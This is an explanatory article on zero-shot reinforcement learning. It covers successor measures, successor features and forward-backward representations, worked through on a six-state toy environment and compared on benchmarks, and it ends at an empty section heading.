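# Zero-shot reinforcement learning agents that learn policies for all reward functions

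## What a zero-shot agent is and the mathematics it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns from a numerical reward that defines its task. A cleaning robot might earn 1 point for each second at its charging station and lose 5 for each collision. The learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour over many trials until the total stops rising. The resulting behaviour is specific to that reward, so if the owner later wants the robot to patrol the hallway, the reward changes and training starts over.

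In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first trains in an environment without rewards. Someone then specifies a reward, and the agent has to behave well immediately, without further training. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) gives the example of commands like "fetch this object while avoiding that area". Because a single network of this kind can produce a wide range of behaviours, researchers have begun to call it a behavioural foundation model, after the large pretrained models of language and vision. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "zero-shot reinforcement learning" and "behavioural foundation model" as names for the same paradigm.

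Even an environment with a handful of states has infinitely many possible reward functions, and no agent can train on all of them. Learning policies for all of them is more plausible than it sounds because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the reward. Most of the mathematics in the field builds on this fact.

### An environment without a reward

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Without r, it is a reward-free Markov decision process, which is all that a zero-shot agent has to train on. Rewards here depend only on the state. In some papers, they also depend on the action, which changes little besides the notation.

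A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines the return as the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if an agent starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows π. A policy is optimal for a reward function r if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

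The fork is a toy environment with six states, invented for illustration. The agent moves from S to A or H, and from H to B, C or D. A, B, C and D are absorbing, meaning the agent stays there whatever it does. The discount factor is 0.9.

The successor measure of a policy is the time the policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

M(s, a, x) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = x), starting in s with action a and following π afterwards.

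Under the policy that goes to A, the agent is in S at step 0, so S gets 1. The agent is in A from step 1 onwards, so A gets 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. Under the policy that goes to B, S again gets 1, H gets 0.9 for the single visit at step 1, and B gets 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1 in total for the visits from step 2 onwards.

| Policy, starting from S | S | H | A | B | C | D | Total |
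|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row adds up to 10 because the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) under any policy. A policy can only change how those 10 units are distributed. Because the road to B is longer, B can receive at most 8.1, while A can receive 9.

For finite environments, the idea goes back to Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) extended it to continuous spaces. The word "measure" is used because the chance of hitting any exact state in a continuous space is usually zero, so time has to be counted over regions instead.

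Papers differ on whether the count includes the starting state. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) includes it, as the table does. Touati and colleagues begin with the next state, so the first policy scores 10 at A and the second scores 1 at H and 9 at B. Both conventions rank the policies in the same order because all the policies share the starting state, but mixing formulas from the two papers gives an error of a factor of γ.

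Multiplying by 1 − γ reduces the ten units to one. The result, averaged over starting states if the start is random, is the policy's occupancy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as the discounted share of visits to each state. When every run of the fork starts at S, the policy that goes to B has occupancy 0.1 at S, 0.09 at H and 0.81 at B. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a more physical interpretation, in which a state's occupancy is the probability of finding the agent there when it is stopped after a random number of steps. That number is drawn from a geometric distribution with mean γ/(1 − γ), which is nine here.

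### Why value is linear in the reward

By definition Q(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ E[r(sₜ)]. The expected reward at step t is the reward of each state times the probability of being in it, so E[r(sₜ)] = Σₓ Pr(sₜ = x) r(x). Substitute this and exchange the two sums, which is harmless because rewards are bounded and γ is below 1:

Q(s, a) = Σₓ [Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = x)] r(x) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) r(x).

The term in brackets is the successor measure. If we write it as a matrix M and the reward as a vector r, then Q = M r. In continuous spaces, an integral replaces the sum. Blier and colleagues point out that each entry of M is the value of a reward of 1 at state x and 0 everywhere else. Any other reward is a weighted sum of these unit rewards, so its value is the same weighted sum of the corresponding entries of M.

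Suppose the reward in the fork is 1 at A and 1.2 at B. Going to A is worth 9 and going to B is worth 8.1 × 1.2 = 9.72, so B is better. Adding a penalty of 1 at H lowers the value of going to B by 0.9, to 8.82, which makes A better. Neither calculation requires another step in the environment.

Zero-shot agents exploit this separation between M, which depends only on the environment and the policy, and r, which defines the task and contains nothing about how the environment works. An agent can therefore do the laborious part, learning where actions lead in the long run, before it is given a task. This learning needs no reward signal because M satisfies its own Bellman equation: the discounted time spent in x from now on is 1 if the agent is in x now and 0 otherwise, plus γ times the discounted time spent in x from the next state on. In the fork, an agent already in A spends 10 units there,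 so an agent that steps from S to A spends 0.9 × 10 = 9. At each recorded transition, a learning algorithm can adjust its estimate of M to fit this equation more closely. Touati and Ollivier stress that every transition is useful because it reaches some state. By contrast, an ordinary agent with a rare reward learns nothing until it first finds that reward.

The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, but the best achievable value generally is not, because it is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each policy. For example, the best value from S is 9 with a reward of 1 at A alone and 8.1 with a reward of 1 at B alone. With both rewards in place it is still 9 rather than the sum, 17.1, because the agent has to choose between them. An agent that knows the successor measure of one policy can therefore evaluate that policy on every reward function and still not know which policy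 is best for a given one.

One could compute M r for each policy and choose the best. This is easy in the fork, where only four behaviours from S are worth comparing, one for each absorbing state, but with 100 states and four actions there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, roughly 10⁶⁰. Practical methods such as successor features and forward-backward representations avoid this search by encoding the reward as a short list of numbers, the task vector z, which then selects the policy. Successor features predict a few chosen features of future states, while forward-backward representations learn a compressed form of M for a whole family of policies.

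### What counts as zero-shot

Touati and colleagues set the requirement that most later work adopts. The agent computes a compact representation of its environment from samples of reward-free transitions. When given a reward function, it must immediately produce a good policy "via only elementary computations without any further planning or ...". A good policy ideally performs about as well as an ordinary agent trained on the same transitions with that task's rewards added.

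Without the word "compact" in this definition, the problem would have a trivial solution, which is to list all possible rewards up to some precision and learn the optimal policy for each. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) makes the same point by noting that the task vector could be the reward function itself. A usable agent has a task vector of modest length, so different rewards share a policy, and for Ollivier the point is to decide which rewards should share one.

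"Elementary" is a looser term. The reward may be given as an explicit formula or as a modest set of states labelled with rewards, and Touati and colleagues reserve "truly zero-shot" for the formula. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict standard called instant extraction, under which the computation needed to obtain the policy must not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. Searching through stored policies fails this test, but the field commonly accepts some methods that do so, and there is no sharp boundary. Only the reward can be new. Ollivier's *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) notes that successor features handle new tasks within one environment with fixed dynamics, so an environment in which a wall has been moved is a different problem.

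Two older kinds of agent nearly meet the requirement. A goal-reaching agent learns a policy for each target state. In the fork, it could follow the instruction "reach B" but not "1 at A, 1.2 at B, minus 1 at H", because it wasn't trained on mixtures of goals. Di Ventura and colleagues classify it as a restricted case of a zero-shot agent, with the goal state as the task vector. The other kind learns a world model, which predicts the next state, and searches through predicted futures once it is given the reward. It can handle the mixed reward, but its search is the planning that the requirement rules out. Usage varies, though, and *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) counts world models combined with planning among the zero-shot approaches.

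How much an agent loses by not planning is partly an empirical question. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared zero-shot, goal-reaching and planning agents in simple navigation worlds. In one test, the training recordings never passed through the door between two rooms, and the goal always lay in the other room. A zero-shot method called HILP, which arranges states so that distance reflects the number of steps between them, succeeded every time, compared with 34% for the planner and 26% for the best goal-reaching agent. When the task changed to evading a pursuer, the planner kept its distance better than HILP, and the goal-reaching agents could not be used because they can only reach states, not avoid them. Only the planner coped well with unfamiliar mazes, though its evaluation ran about 100 times slower. Planning does not generally make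 up for limited data, however. *AnyGoal* (2026) reports that a world model trained on one manipulation task, Push-T, did poorly on a variant called Avoid-T, even though the training data covered each of the states and actions involved.

### Three things that "coverage" can mean

All these agents depend on what their data contain, which is usually called "coverage". But "a high-coverage state" can mean at least three things.

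It can mean a state that is common in the data. Ollivier writes ρ for the distribution of states in the training set. Suppose the data for the fork come from random actions, in runs that end with probability 0.1 after each step. Then A makes up 45% of the recorded states and H only 4.5%.

It can also mean a state from which the agent can reach many others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) writes Reach(s) for the set of states that some policy can reach from s. From A that set is A alone, while from H the agent can still reach B, C or D. The count depends on the time limit. Within one step the agent can reach three states from H and two from S, but at exactly two steps it can reach four from S and still three from H. This sense of coverage is close to control. One measure of control is empowerment, the largest amount of information an agent's choices can carry about its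 future state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) explains that in a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. Another measure is average optimal value, the best return from a state averaged over many rewards.

The remaining sense describes behaviour. Pratticò and colleagues look for a single policy whose occupancy spreads widely over the reachable states. In a finite environment, they score a policy by the sum of its squared occupancies, so a lower score means a more even spread. Going to A scores 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and going to B scores 0.67. A policy that picks A about 22% of the time, and otherwise goes to H and chooses evenly among B, C and D, has the lowest possible score in the fork, about 0.19 (a calculation from their definition, not a published result).

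These senses differ even with only six states. A is the most common state in the random data but leaves the agent no choices. H offers the most choices for the next step. The evenly spread policy passes through H in 78% of runs, yet H has the smallest occupancy of any state under that policy, about 7%. Pratticò and colleagues also warn that a method may discover many states during training and still end with a policy that stays in a small region.

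The formula Q = M r gives a policy only once r is specified. If the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is worth 0, so every policy is optimal. But an agent without a reward still acts. It may be collecting the data it will train on, a problem that Touati and Ollivier say their method does not solve. Or it may have finished training and have to find the reward by visiting states, which Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) study in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*. What does such an agent do before it has a reward, and does its training favour some states over others? An agent that prepares for every reward has to prepare for rewards at B, C and D, which all lie behind H. Training might make it prefer H, for the control H offers, or prefer states that are rare in its data, or it might leave the agent with no preference among states until it receives a reward.

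## Successor features: policies for every reward built from fixed features

The formula Q = M r requires one number for every state, both in the reward and in each row of M. A robot with a camera has too many possible states to list, but most rewards that people want depend on a few properties of a state, such as the robot's speed or whether it is holding a cup. Successor features keep the formula but replace the states with these properties. The agent can then handle a reward exactly only if it can be expressed in terms of the chosen properties.

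### From counting states to counting features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, generalised Dayan's 1993 successor representation from states to features. A feature map φ assigns to each state a list of d numbers, its features. The task vector z, also d numbers long, gives the worth of each feature, and the reward is the inner product of the two:

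r(s) = φ(s)·z = φ₁(s)z₁ + … + φ_d(s)z_d.

Early papers write w for these weights, though *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) already uses the name "task vector". The successor features ψ of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent can expect to collect:

ψ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ E[φ(sₜ)], starting in s with action a and following the policy afterwards.

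Since z does not change over time, it moves outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ E[φ(sₜ)·z] = (Σₜ γᵗ E[φ(sₜ)])·z = ψ(s, a)·z.

So an agent that knows ψ for a policy can evaluate that policy on any reward of the form φ·z with d multiplications. If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, then ψ is a row of M and z lists the reward of every state, which is Dayan's case. Like M, ψ satisfies a Bellman equation, in which the discounted sum of features from the present state on equals the present state's features plus γ times the sum from the next state on.

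The states in the fork have two features, warmth and light. A is warm, B is lit, C is both, and S, H and D are neither, so φ(A) = (1, 0), φ(B) = (0, 1), φ(C) = (1, 1), and φ(S) = φ(H) = φ(D) = (0, 0). The table shows the value of going from S to each destination under four task vectors.

| Destination | ψ from S | z = (1, 1) | z = (1, −1) | z = (−1, 1) | z = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 0) | 9 | 9 | −9 | −9 |
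| B | (0, 8.1) | 8.1 | −8.1 | 8.1 | −8.1 |
| C | (8.1, 8.1) | 16.2 | 0 | 0 | −16.2 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two numbers per task are enough to make any of the four destinations the best one.

### Combining policies the agent already has

Listing every sensible policy, as the table does, is impossible in a large environment. Barreto and colleagues assume that the agent has stored the successor features of a few policies, each optimal for some earlier task. Given a new z, the agent computes ψ·z in each state for every pair of stored policy and available action, and takes the action from the pair with the highest value. The researchers call this generalised policy improvement and prove that, if the stored ψ are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state.

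It can also do better than all of them. Suppose the agent in the fork has stored the best policies for z = (1, 0) and z = (−1, 1). The first goes from S to A, but from H it would go to C, the only warm state within reach. The second goes to B. On the new task z = (1, 1), these policies earn 9 and 8.1 from S. But moving to H and then following the first policy earns 16.2, so the agent goes to H and then to C, which neither stored policy reaches from S.

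A second theorem bounds the shortfall from the optimal policy. With exact ψ, the shortfall is at most the product of 2/(1 − γ), the length of the longest feature vector, and the distance between the new z and the nearest stored z. With γ = 0.9 the first factor is 20, so the bound is informative only if the agent has already solved a very similar task.

Barreto and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated four-room building over 250 tasks, with the values of three classes of object changing every 20,000 steps. Their agent collected more than twice as much reward per task as one that reused old policies by another method. Because it kept learning during each task, this is evidence of faster learning rather than zero-shot behaviour. A test with a simulated arm came closer to zero-shot behaviour, since training on four of 12 target positions also improved performance on the other eight.

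*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example where the procedure fails. A traveller arrives in a city and knows the best place for coffee and the best place for food. Other places serve both, but finding them takes some effort. For someone who wants coffee and food equally, with weights of 0.71 each, either known place is worth 0.71, while a place that serves both at quality 0.71 is worth 1 minus a penalty for the effort of searching. The two stored policies, "go for coffee" and "go for food", would choose their usual places even after a search. Searching therefore only lowers the return under both policies, so the combined policy never searches.

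### One network for every task vector

Borsa and colleagues' remedy is to learn the successor features of a whole continuous family of policies. This requires some way to name a policy, and they name each policy by the task for which it is optimal. A single neural network, the universal successor features approximator, takes a state, an action and z, and outputs ψ(s, a, z). The policy for z is then

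π_z(s) = the action a that maximises ψ(s, a, z)·z.

The vector z selects the policy as an input to ψ, and it also multiplies ψ to weight the features that the policy collects. The definition is circular because π_z depends on ψ, which describes the consequences of following π_z, so training has to improve both together.

A training step starts with a recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, and a randomly drawn z. The algorithm uses the current network to find the action a′ with the highest estimated value in s′ for this z. It computes the target φ(s) + γψ(s′, a′, z) and adjusts the network to move ψ(s, a, z) towards it. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the ψ in the target, so the target changes only gradually.

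For the recorded step from S to H, suppose the network currently estimates that going from H to B collects (0, 6) and going to C collects (5, 5). For z = (1, 1), C looks better, with 10 against 6, so the target is 0.9 × (5, 5) = (4.5, 4.5). For z = (−1, 1), B looks better, with 6 against 0, so the target is 0.9 × (0, 6) = (0, 5.4). One transition can thus train the policies of any number of tasks, and the data contains no rewards. The algorithm draws z from a distribution that acts as a reward prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions the agent prepares for.

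Touati and colleagues simplify the step by training only the number ψ(s, a, z)·z, which determines the policy, to fit its own Bellman equation, without constraining the rest of the vector. This improved performance in their tests. For robots, whose actions are continuous, they add a second network that learns to output the best action, because a program can't compare infinitely many actions.

Borsa and colleagues tested how well the network handles a z it has not trained on, using a simulated room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons, with one feature for collecting each. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one kind of object, while the training algorithm drew z from a small region around those tasks. It then handled unseen mixtures of the tasks without further learning, including some that penalised certain objects, though its training had included no negative rewards.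 With this small region, generalised policy improvement over the four trained policies did better than feeding the new z directly into the network. When the researchers drew z from a region five times as wide, feeding it in directly did nearly as well. Later zero-shot agents mostly use this direct method, which needs no search through stored policies, so they depend on training having covered values near the z they receive.

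### From a reward to a task vector

People do not usually state a task as a vector of feature weights. They supply a formula or labelled states, of which Touati and colleagues used 10,000 for most tasks. The agent obtains z by ordinary least squares, choosing the z for which φ·z fits the labels best on average over the data distribution ρ:

z = arg min E_ρ[(r(s) − φ(s)·z)²] = E_ρ[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E_ρ[φ r].

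If the reward equals φ·z for some z, the regression finds that z, and the policy is optimal if the network is perfectly trained. These rewards form the span of the features, which has d dimensions, whereas the space of all rewards has one dimension per state.

The reward of 1 at A and 1.2 at B lies outside the span of warmth and light. Any z that gives 1 at A and 1.2 at B must give 2.2 at C, where the true reward is 0. Suppose the labelled states come from the random data described earlier, in which A makes up 45% of the states and B, C and D 13.5% each. Least squares then gives z ≈ (0.71, 0.24), which amounts to a reward of 0.71 at A, 0.24 at B and 0.96 at C. Under this substitute reward, going to A is worth 6.4, going to B 2.0 and going to C 7.7. The agent goes to C and earns nothing, though 9.72 was available at B. (This calculation and the later ones on the fork are deductions from the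 definitions, not published results.)

The agent has behaved optimally for the reward in the span closest to the true reward, not for the true reward itself. Which reward is closest depends on the data. If C appeared twice as often relative to the other states, least squares would give z ≈ (0.63, −0.02), and the agent would go to A and earn 9, even though the environment, the features and the true reward were unchanged. The worst case is a reward of 1 at D alone. Because φ(D) = (0, 0), the regression returns z = (0, 0), and the agent has no reason to prefer any policy.

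Di Ventura and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the chosen policy is at most a constant times the error in fitting the reward plus another constant times the error in the learned ψ. More training reduces only the second term, so performance still depends on well-chosen features, a dependence they call "the curse of φ".

### Learning the features

A few well-chosen features can express many tasks. Touati and colleagues consider n states arranged in a circle, where the agent can step left or right. One feature per state would let the agent reach any goal, but two are enough: φ(s) = (cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n)). For a goal state g, setting z = φ(g) gives the reward φ(s)·z = cos(2π(s − g)/n). This reward peaks at g and falls off on both sides, so the best policy takes the shorter route to g.

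Coordinates make much worse features. In a maze, the position (x, y) describes the state completely, but rewards of the form ax + by can only express the goal of going as far as possible in some direction. Touati and colleagues say this is probably why features from autoencoders, networks trained to compress a state and reconstruct it, failed in their maze.

The sine and cosine are examples of Laplacian eigenfunctions. To find such functions in a general environment, one treats states as points and observed transitions as links between them, and looks for features that change as little as possible along the links. A constant feature would never change but would be useless, so a second term in the training loss requires the features to vary over the data and be uncorrelated with one another. The resulting features vary gradually over the environment and place states on opposite sides of a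 wall far apart if the way around it is long. Of the ten kinds of features that Touati and colleagues tested, only these did well consistently. They reached 74% of the score of an ordinary agent trained on the same data with rewards, second to forward-backward representations, which learn their features and policies together.

HILP trains φ so that the straight-line distance between φ(s) and φ(g) approximates the number of steps from s to g. The agent then trains on rewards of the form (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, which are larger the further a step moves φ in the direction z. Because straight-line distance is the same in both directions, it can't accurately represent one-way routes, such as the one in the fork, where an agent can go from S to A but never back.

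Both methods fix φ before the agent learns ψ, so the features may not suit the second stage. Di Ventura and colleagues' TD-JEPA trains φ and ψ together. A predictor receives φ(s), an action and z, and its target is φ(s′) plus γ times its own prediction from s′. This is the Bellman equation for successor features, so the predictor learns to approximate ψ while the same loss shapes φ.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, ask whether such complex methods are necessary. Their method, RLDP, learns φ by predicting the features of future states, up to five steps ahead, from the current features and the actions taken. The loss uses neither a policy nor a Bellman equation, so feature learning doesn't rely on guesses about actions missing from the data.

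Prediction alone has a flaw known as collapse. If φ assigns the same vector to every state, the next vector is perfectly predictable and the loss is zero, but φ·z is then the same everywhere and no policy is better than another. The usual safeguard is to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of φ. Jajoo and colleagues found that this prevents complete collapse, yet the features of different states still grew more alike as training went on, which shrinks the set of rewards the agent can express. Their remedy is to add the penalty

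λ‖E[φφᵀ] − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero only if each feature has an average square of 1 and the product of any two different features averages zero, which identical vectors cannot satisfy. They also rescale every feature vector to the same length. Even λ = 0.01 stopped the growing similarity, and λ = 1 gave the best returns. The penalty also simplifies the regression. When E[φφᵀ] is close to I, its inverse is too, so RLDP takes z to be the average of φ times r.

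RLDP and PSM score close to each other on ExoRL, a benchmark with broad exploratory data. PSM, short for proto successor measure, learns building blocks for the successor measures of many policies. Jajoo and colleagues report scores for 16 tasks, on a scale that runs to about 1,000. With each method at its preferred feature size, the scores average 629 for RLDP, 612 for PSM, 544 for forward-backward representations, 389 for Laplacian features and 285 for HILP. RLDP leads because of four tasks in which a point moves to a corner. On the other 12 tasks, which involve walking and running, PSM averages 645 and RLDP averages 615.

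RLDP's advantage is clearer on D4RL, where the recordings come from one or two policies and cover much less. It had the best average on five of six tasks. On data from a simulated running cheetah, for example, it averaged 86, against 68 for HILP and 52 for forward-backward representations. Three of its leads over HILP were too large to attribute to chance. In a separate test on three of these datasets, adding the penalty to prediction raised the cheetah's score from 49 to 89 and a hopping robot's from 55 to 76, but a walking robot's only from 98 to 101. Adding a Bellman loss as well left the cheetah's score unchanged and cut the walking robot's to 27.

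### What least squares gets wrong

Better features don't change the regression that turns a reward into z. In the fork, the reward is 1 at A and 1.2 at B, so B is the best destination. The network already contained a policy that goes to B, given by z = (−1, 1), but least squares selected a different one.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that this happens often. Least squares minimises the average error over the data, so when high-reward states are rare, a good fit can still give them low rewards and give high rewards to states that should have none. The researchers prove that the loss from optimising a substitute reward is at most the largest error in the reward times the difference between the successor measures of the chosen policy and the optimal one. Least squares tries to reduce only the reward error, but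 the agent loses nothing if either factor is zero. For example, the vector (−1, 1) gets the reward at A wrong by 2, but its policy visits the same states as the optimal policy.

The second is impossible to compute without knowing the optimal policy. Tu and colleagues use a substitute for it, based on the observation that rewards which rank states in the same order tend to produce similar behaviour. They split the labelled states into a high-reward group G and a low-reward group N, and minimise

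log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z).

The first term is large when some state in G has a low fitted reward, and the second is large when some state in N has a high one. Another term, weighted by λ, keeps the fitted rewards close to those of least squares. The method, BLS, starts from the least-squares z and improves it by gradient descent, which takes about a second and does not change the network. However, several hundred steps of gradient descent only loosely meet the requirement of "only elementary computations".

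The choice of where to divide the states can matter. If G contains both A and B, no z in the fork can rank both of them above C and D. Ranking A above C requires a negative weight on light, and ranking B above C requires a negative weight on warmth. If both weights are negative, D ranks above A and B. With the random data and λ = 0, gradient descent converges to a compromise, z ≈ (0.97, −0.24), and the agent goes to A and earns 9, which is more than the 0 it earned with least squares but less than the 9.72 at B. If G contains only B, gradient descent makes the weight on warmth negative and the agent goes to B.

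Tu and colleagues tested BLS on nine navigation and manipulation tasks from the OGBench benchmark. The table gives average success rates for agents that observe measurements such as joint positions and for agents that see only images.

| Features | Least squares, measurements | BLS, measurements | Least squares, images | BLS, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
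| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% | 35.7% | 39.8% |

With least squares, TD-JEPA performs well below forward-backward representations on measurements, but with BLS it matches them. Much of the apparent difference between the features therefore came from how well least squares suited them. BLS does not always help, and on one large maze it lowered the forward-backward agent's success rate from 52% to 46%. Tu and colleagues also acknowledge that the ranking premise is not guaranteed to hold. The best λ depends on the task, and is small when few states carry a reward and large when most do.

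Adding features widens the span, but it lowered success rates in one of their experiments. On a maze task with HILP features and the same number of labelled states, least squares succeeded 74% of the time with 50 features and 9% with 500. BLS succeeded 88% of the time with 50 features and 80% with 500.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, ZOL, which searches for the z whose policy has the highest estimated return under the true reward. To estimate a return from recorded data, ZOL weights each state by the policy's occupancy there divided by the state's frequency in the data. In the fork, the policy that goes to B has occupancy 0.81 at B, against 0.135 in the data, so B gets a weight of 6. The weighted average reward is 0.135 × 6 × 1.2 = 0.972. The same calculation gives 0.9 for A and 0 for C, so with exact weights the search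 would choose B. ZOL needs a forward-backward agent, which it uses to approximate these weights. In Tu and colleagues' comparison, the approximation removed ZOL's advantage over least squares, with an average success rate of 40.2% against 40.8%. Applying BLS to ZOL's answer raised its rate to 44.3%.

Trying out policies in the environment did not help either. Tu and colleagues tested two methods, ReLA and LoLA, that adjust z during 20 practice episodes with rewards. Averaged over five kinds of features, ReLA succeeded 20.8% of the time and LoLA 27.7%, compared with 28.7% for least squares and 35.1% for BLS, neither of which used practice episodes.

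## Forward-backward representations: learning features and policies together

Successor features require a feature map φ, and the agent can only handle rewards that φ can express. Touati and Ollivier proposed a method that doesn't need φ in advance. Their forward-backward (FB) representation consists of two learned functions, F and B, whose product approximates the successor measure M. B serves as φ and F as ψ, but a single training objective produces both.

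If the product equals M exactly, the agent has an optimal policy for every reward function. A network of practical size only approximates M, so the agent's usefulness in practice depends on which reward functions get worse policies because of the approximation error, and how much worse.

### The two conditions

The forward function F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and outputs d numbers. The backward function B takes a state and also outputs d numbers. Touati and Ollivier require two things of them, for every z:

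π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)·z,

M_z(s, a, x) = F(s, a, z)·B(x) ρ(x).

Here M_z is the successor measure of the policy π_z, and ρ(x) is the share of state x in the data. The first condition defines the policies in the same way as for successor features, with F in place of ψ. The second says that F·B is the discounted time the policy spends in x, divided by how common x is in the data. This only makes sense if the data include every state the agent can reach. (Touati and Ollivier also let B depend on the action, for rewards that do so.)

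Neither condition involves a reward. F depends on z because different policies lead to different futures, but all the policies share one B. Touati and Ollivier think of F as a representation of a state's future and of B as a representation of the ways to reach a state.

### Why the policy is optimal

Once someone specifies a reward r, the agent computes its task vector as an average over the data:

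z_r = E_ρ[r(x)B(x)] = Σₓ ρ(x) r(x) B(x).

Touati and Ollivier prove that the policy for z_r is optimal for r. The proof starts with an arbitrary policy π_z from the family. Its value under r is M_z r, so by the second condition

Q_z(s, a) = Σₓ M_z(s, a, x) r(x) = Σₓ F(s, a, z)·B(x) ρ(x) r(x) = F(s, a, z)·z_r.

F does not depend on x, so it moves outside the sum, and the remaining sum is z_r by definition. The agent can therefore evaluate any of its policies on any reward with one inner product.

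When z = z_r, the policy's Q-function is F(s, a, z_r)·z_r. Under the first condition, this is the quantity the policy maximises, so the policy always takes the best action according to its own Q-function.

A policy with this property is optimal. The Q-function of any policy satisfies Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ E[Q(s′, π(s′))], where s′ is the next state. Since this policy takes the best action in s′, the equation becomes

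Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

This is the Bellman optimality equation, and the optimal Q-function is its only bounded solution.

The best achievable value is not linear in the reward, and the formula F(s, a, z_r)·z_r can also be nonlinear because z_r appears in it twice. For example, when two target positions have equal rewards, z_r is the sum of the two targets' vectors, but F changes as well. In Touati and Ollivier's maze test, the agent went to the nearer target.

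### An exact solution in the fork

In a finite environment, Touati and Ollivier construct an exact solution by giving each state its own dimension. B(x) has a 1 in x's dimension and 0 elsewhere, so z_r is the reward vector with each entry multiplied by ρ. To find F for a given z, they recover the reward, compute its optimal policy and divide that policy's successor measure by ρ.

For the fork with a reward of 1 at A and 1.2 at B, and with the random data used earlier, this gives:

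| | S | H | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data, ρ | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Reward r | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| z = ρr | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.162 | 0 | 0 |
| F at S for the step to A | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F at S for the step to H | 10 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The inner product of F and z is 20 × 0.45 = 9 for the step to A and 60 × 0.162 = 9.72 for the step to H, so the agent goes to H and then to B. With two features and least squares, it had gone to C. If the reward were at C instead, the 60 in F for the step to H would be in the column for C.

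One can also divide each B(x) by ρ(x) and multiply the matching entry of F by ρ(x), which leaves the product unchanged. Then z equals r, and F is a row of M. In this form, the exact representation is a table of successor measures, one for each optimal policy. The construction proves that a solution exists, but it isn't a practical way to find one because it requires solving every task first.

### What a smaller dimension loses

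When B has fewer dimensions than there are states, it cannot distinguish all rewards. Touati and Ollivier prove that if F is as good as it can be for a given B, then π_z is optimal for the least-squares fit of the reward within the span of B. Touati and colleagues point out that FB, like successor features, is exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. FB chooses that family differently, by learning the span of B that best reproduces M.

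In the fork, an agent stays in A, B, C or D for good but only passes through S and H, so errors at S and H add little to the training loss. With four dimensions, the best backward representation gives almost exactly one dimension to each of the four absorbing states. (This calculation assumes that the policies choose B, C and D equally often. Like the other calculations on the fork, it is a deduction and not a published result.) If the reward is 1 at A, 1.2 at B and −1 at H, the fitted reward at H is about 0.06 instead of −1. The agent therefore goes to B and earns 8.82, although going to A would have earned 9.

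Touati and Ollivier expected a similar effect in larger environments. Neighbouring states have similar long-term futures, so a compressed M keeps the large-scale layout of an environment and blurs local detail. In a maze with four rooms, an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal. Its estimated values were visibly blurred, much more than with 75 dimensions. With a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman, performance rose with the dimension, and the agent with the best setting matched one trained specifically to reach goals.

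Prior knowledge can reduce the number of dimensions needed. If the reward depends on only part of the state, B can take just that part as input. In Ms. Pacman, F received the screen images while B received only the player's position. The agent could then represent rewards that are any function of position, whereas using position as φ would allow only linear functions of it.

### How training works

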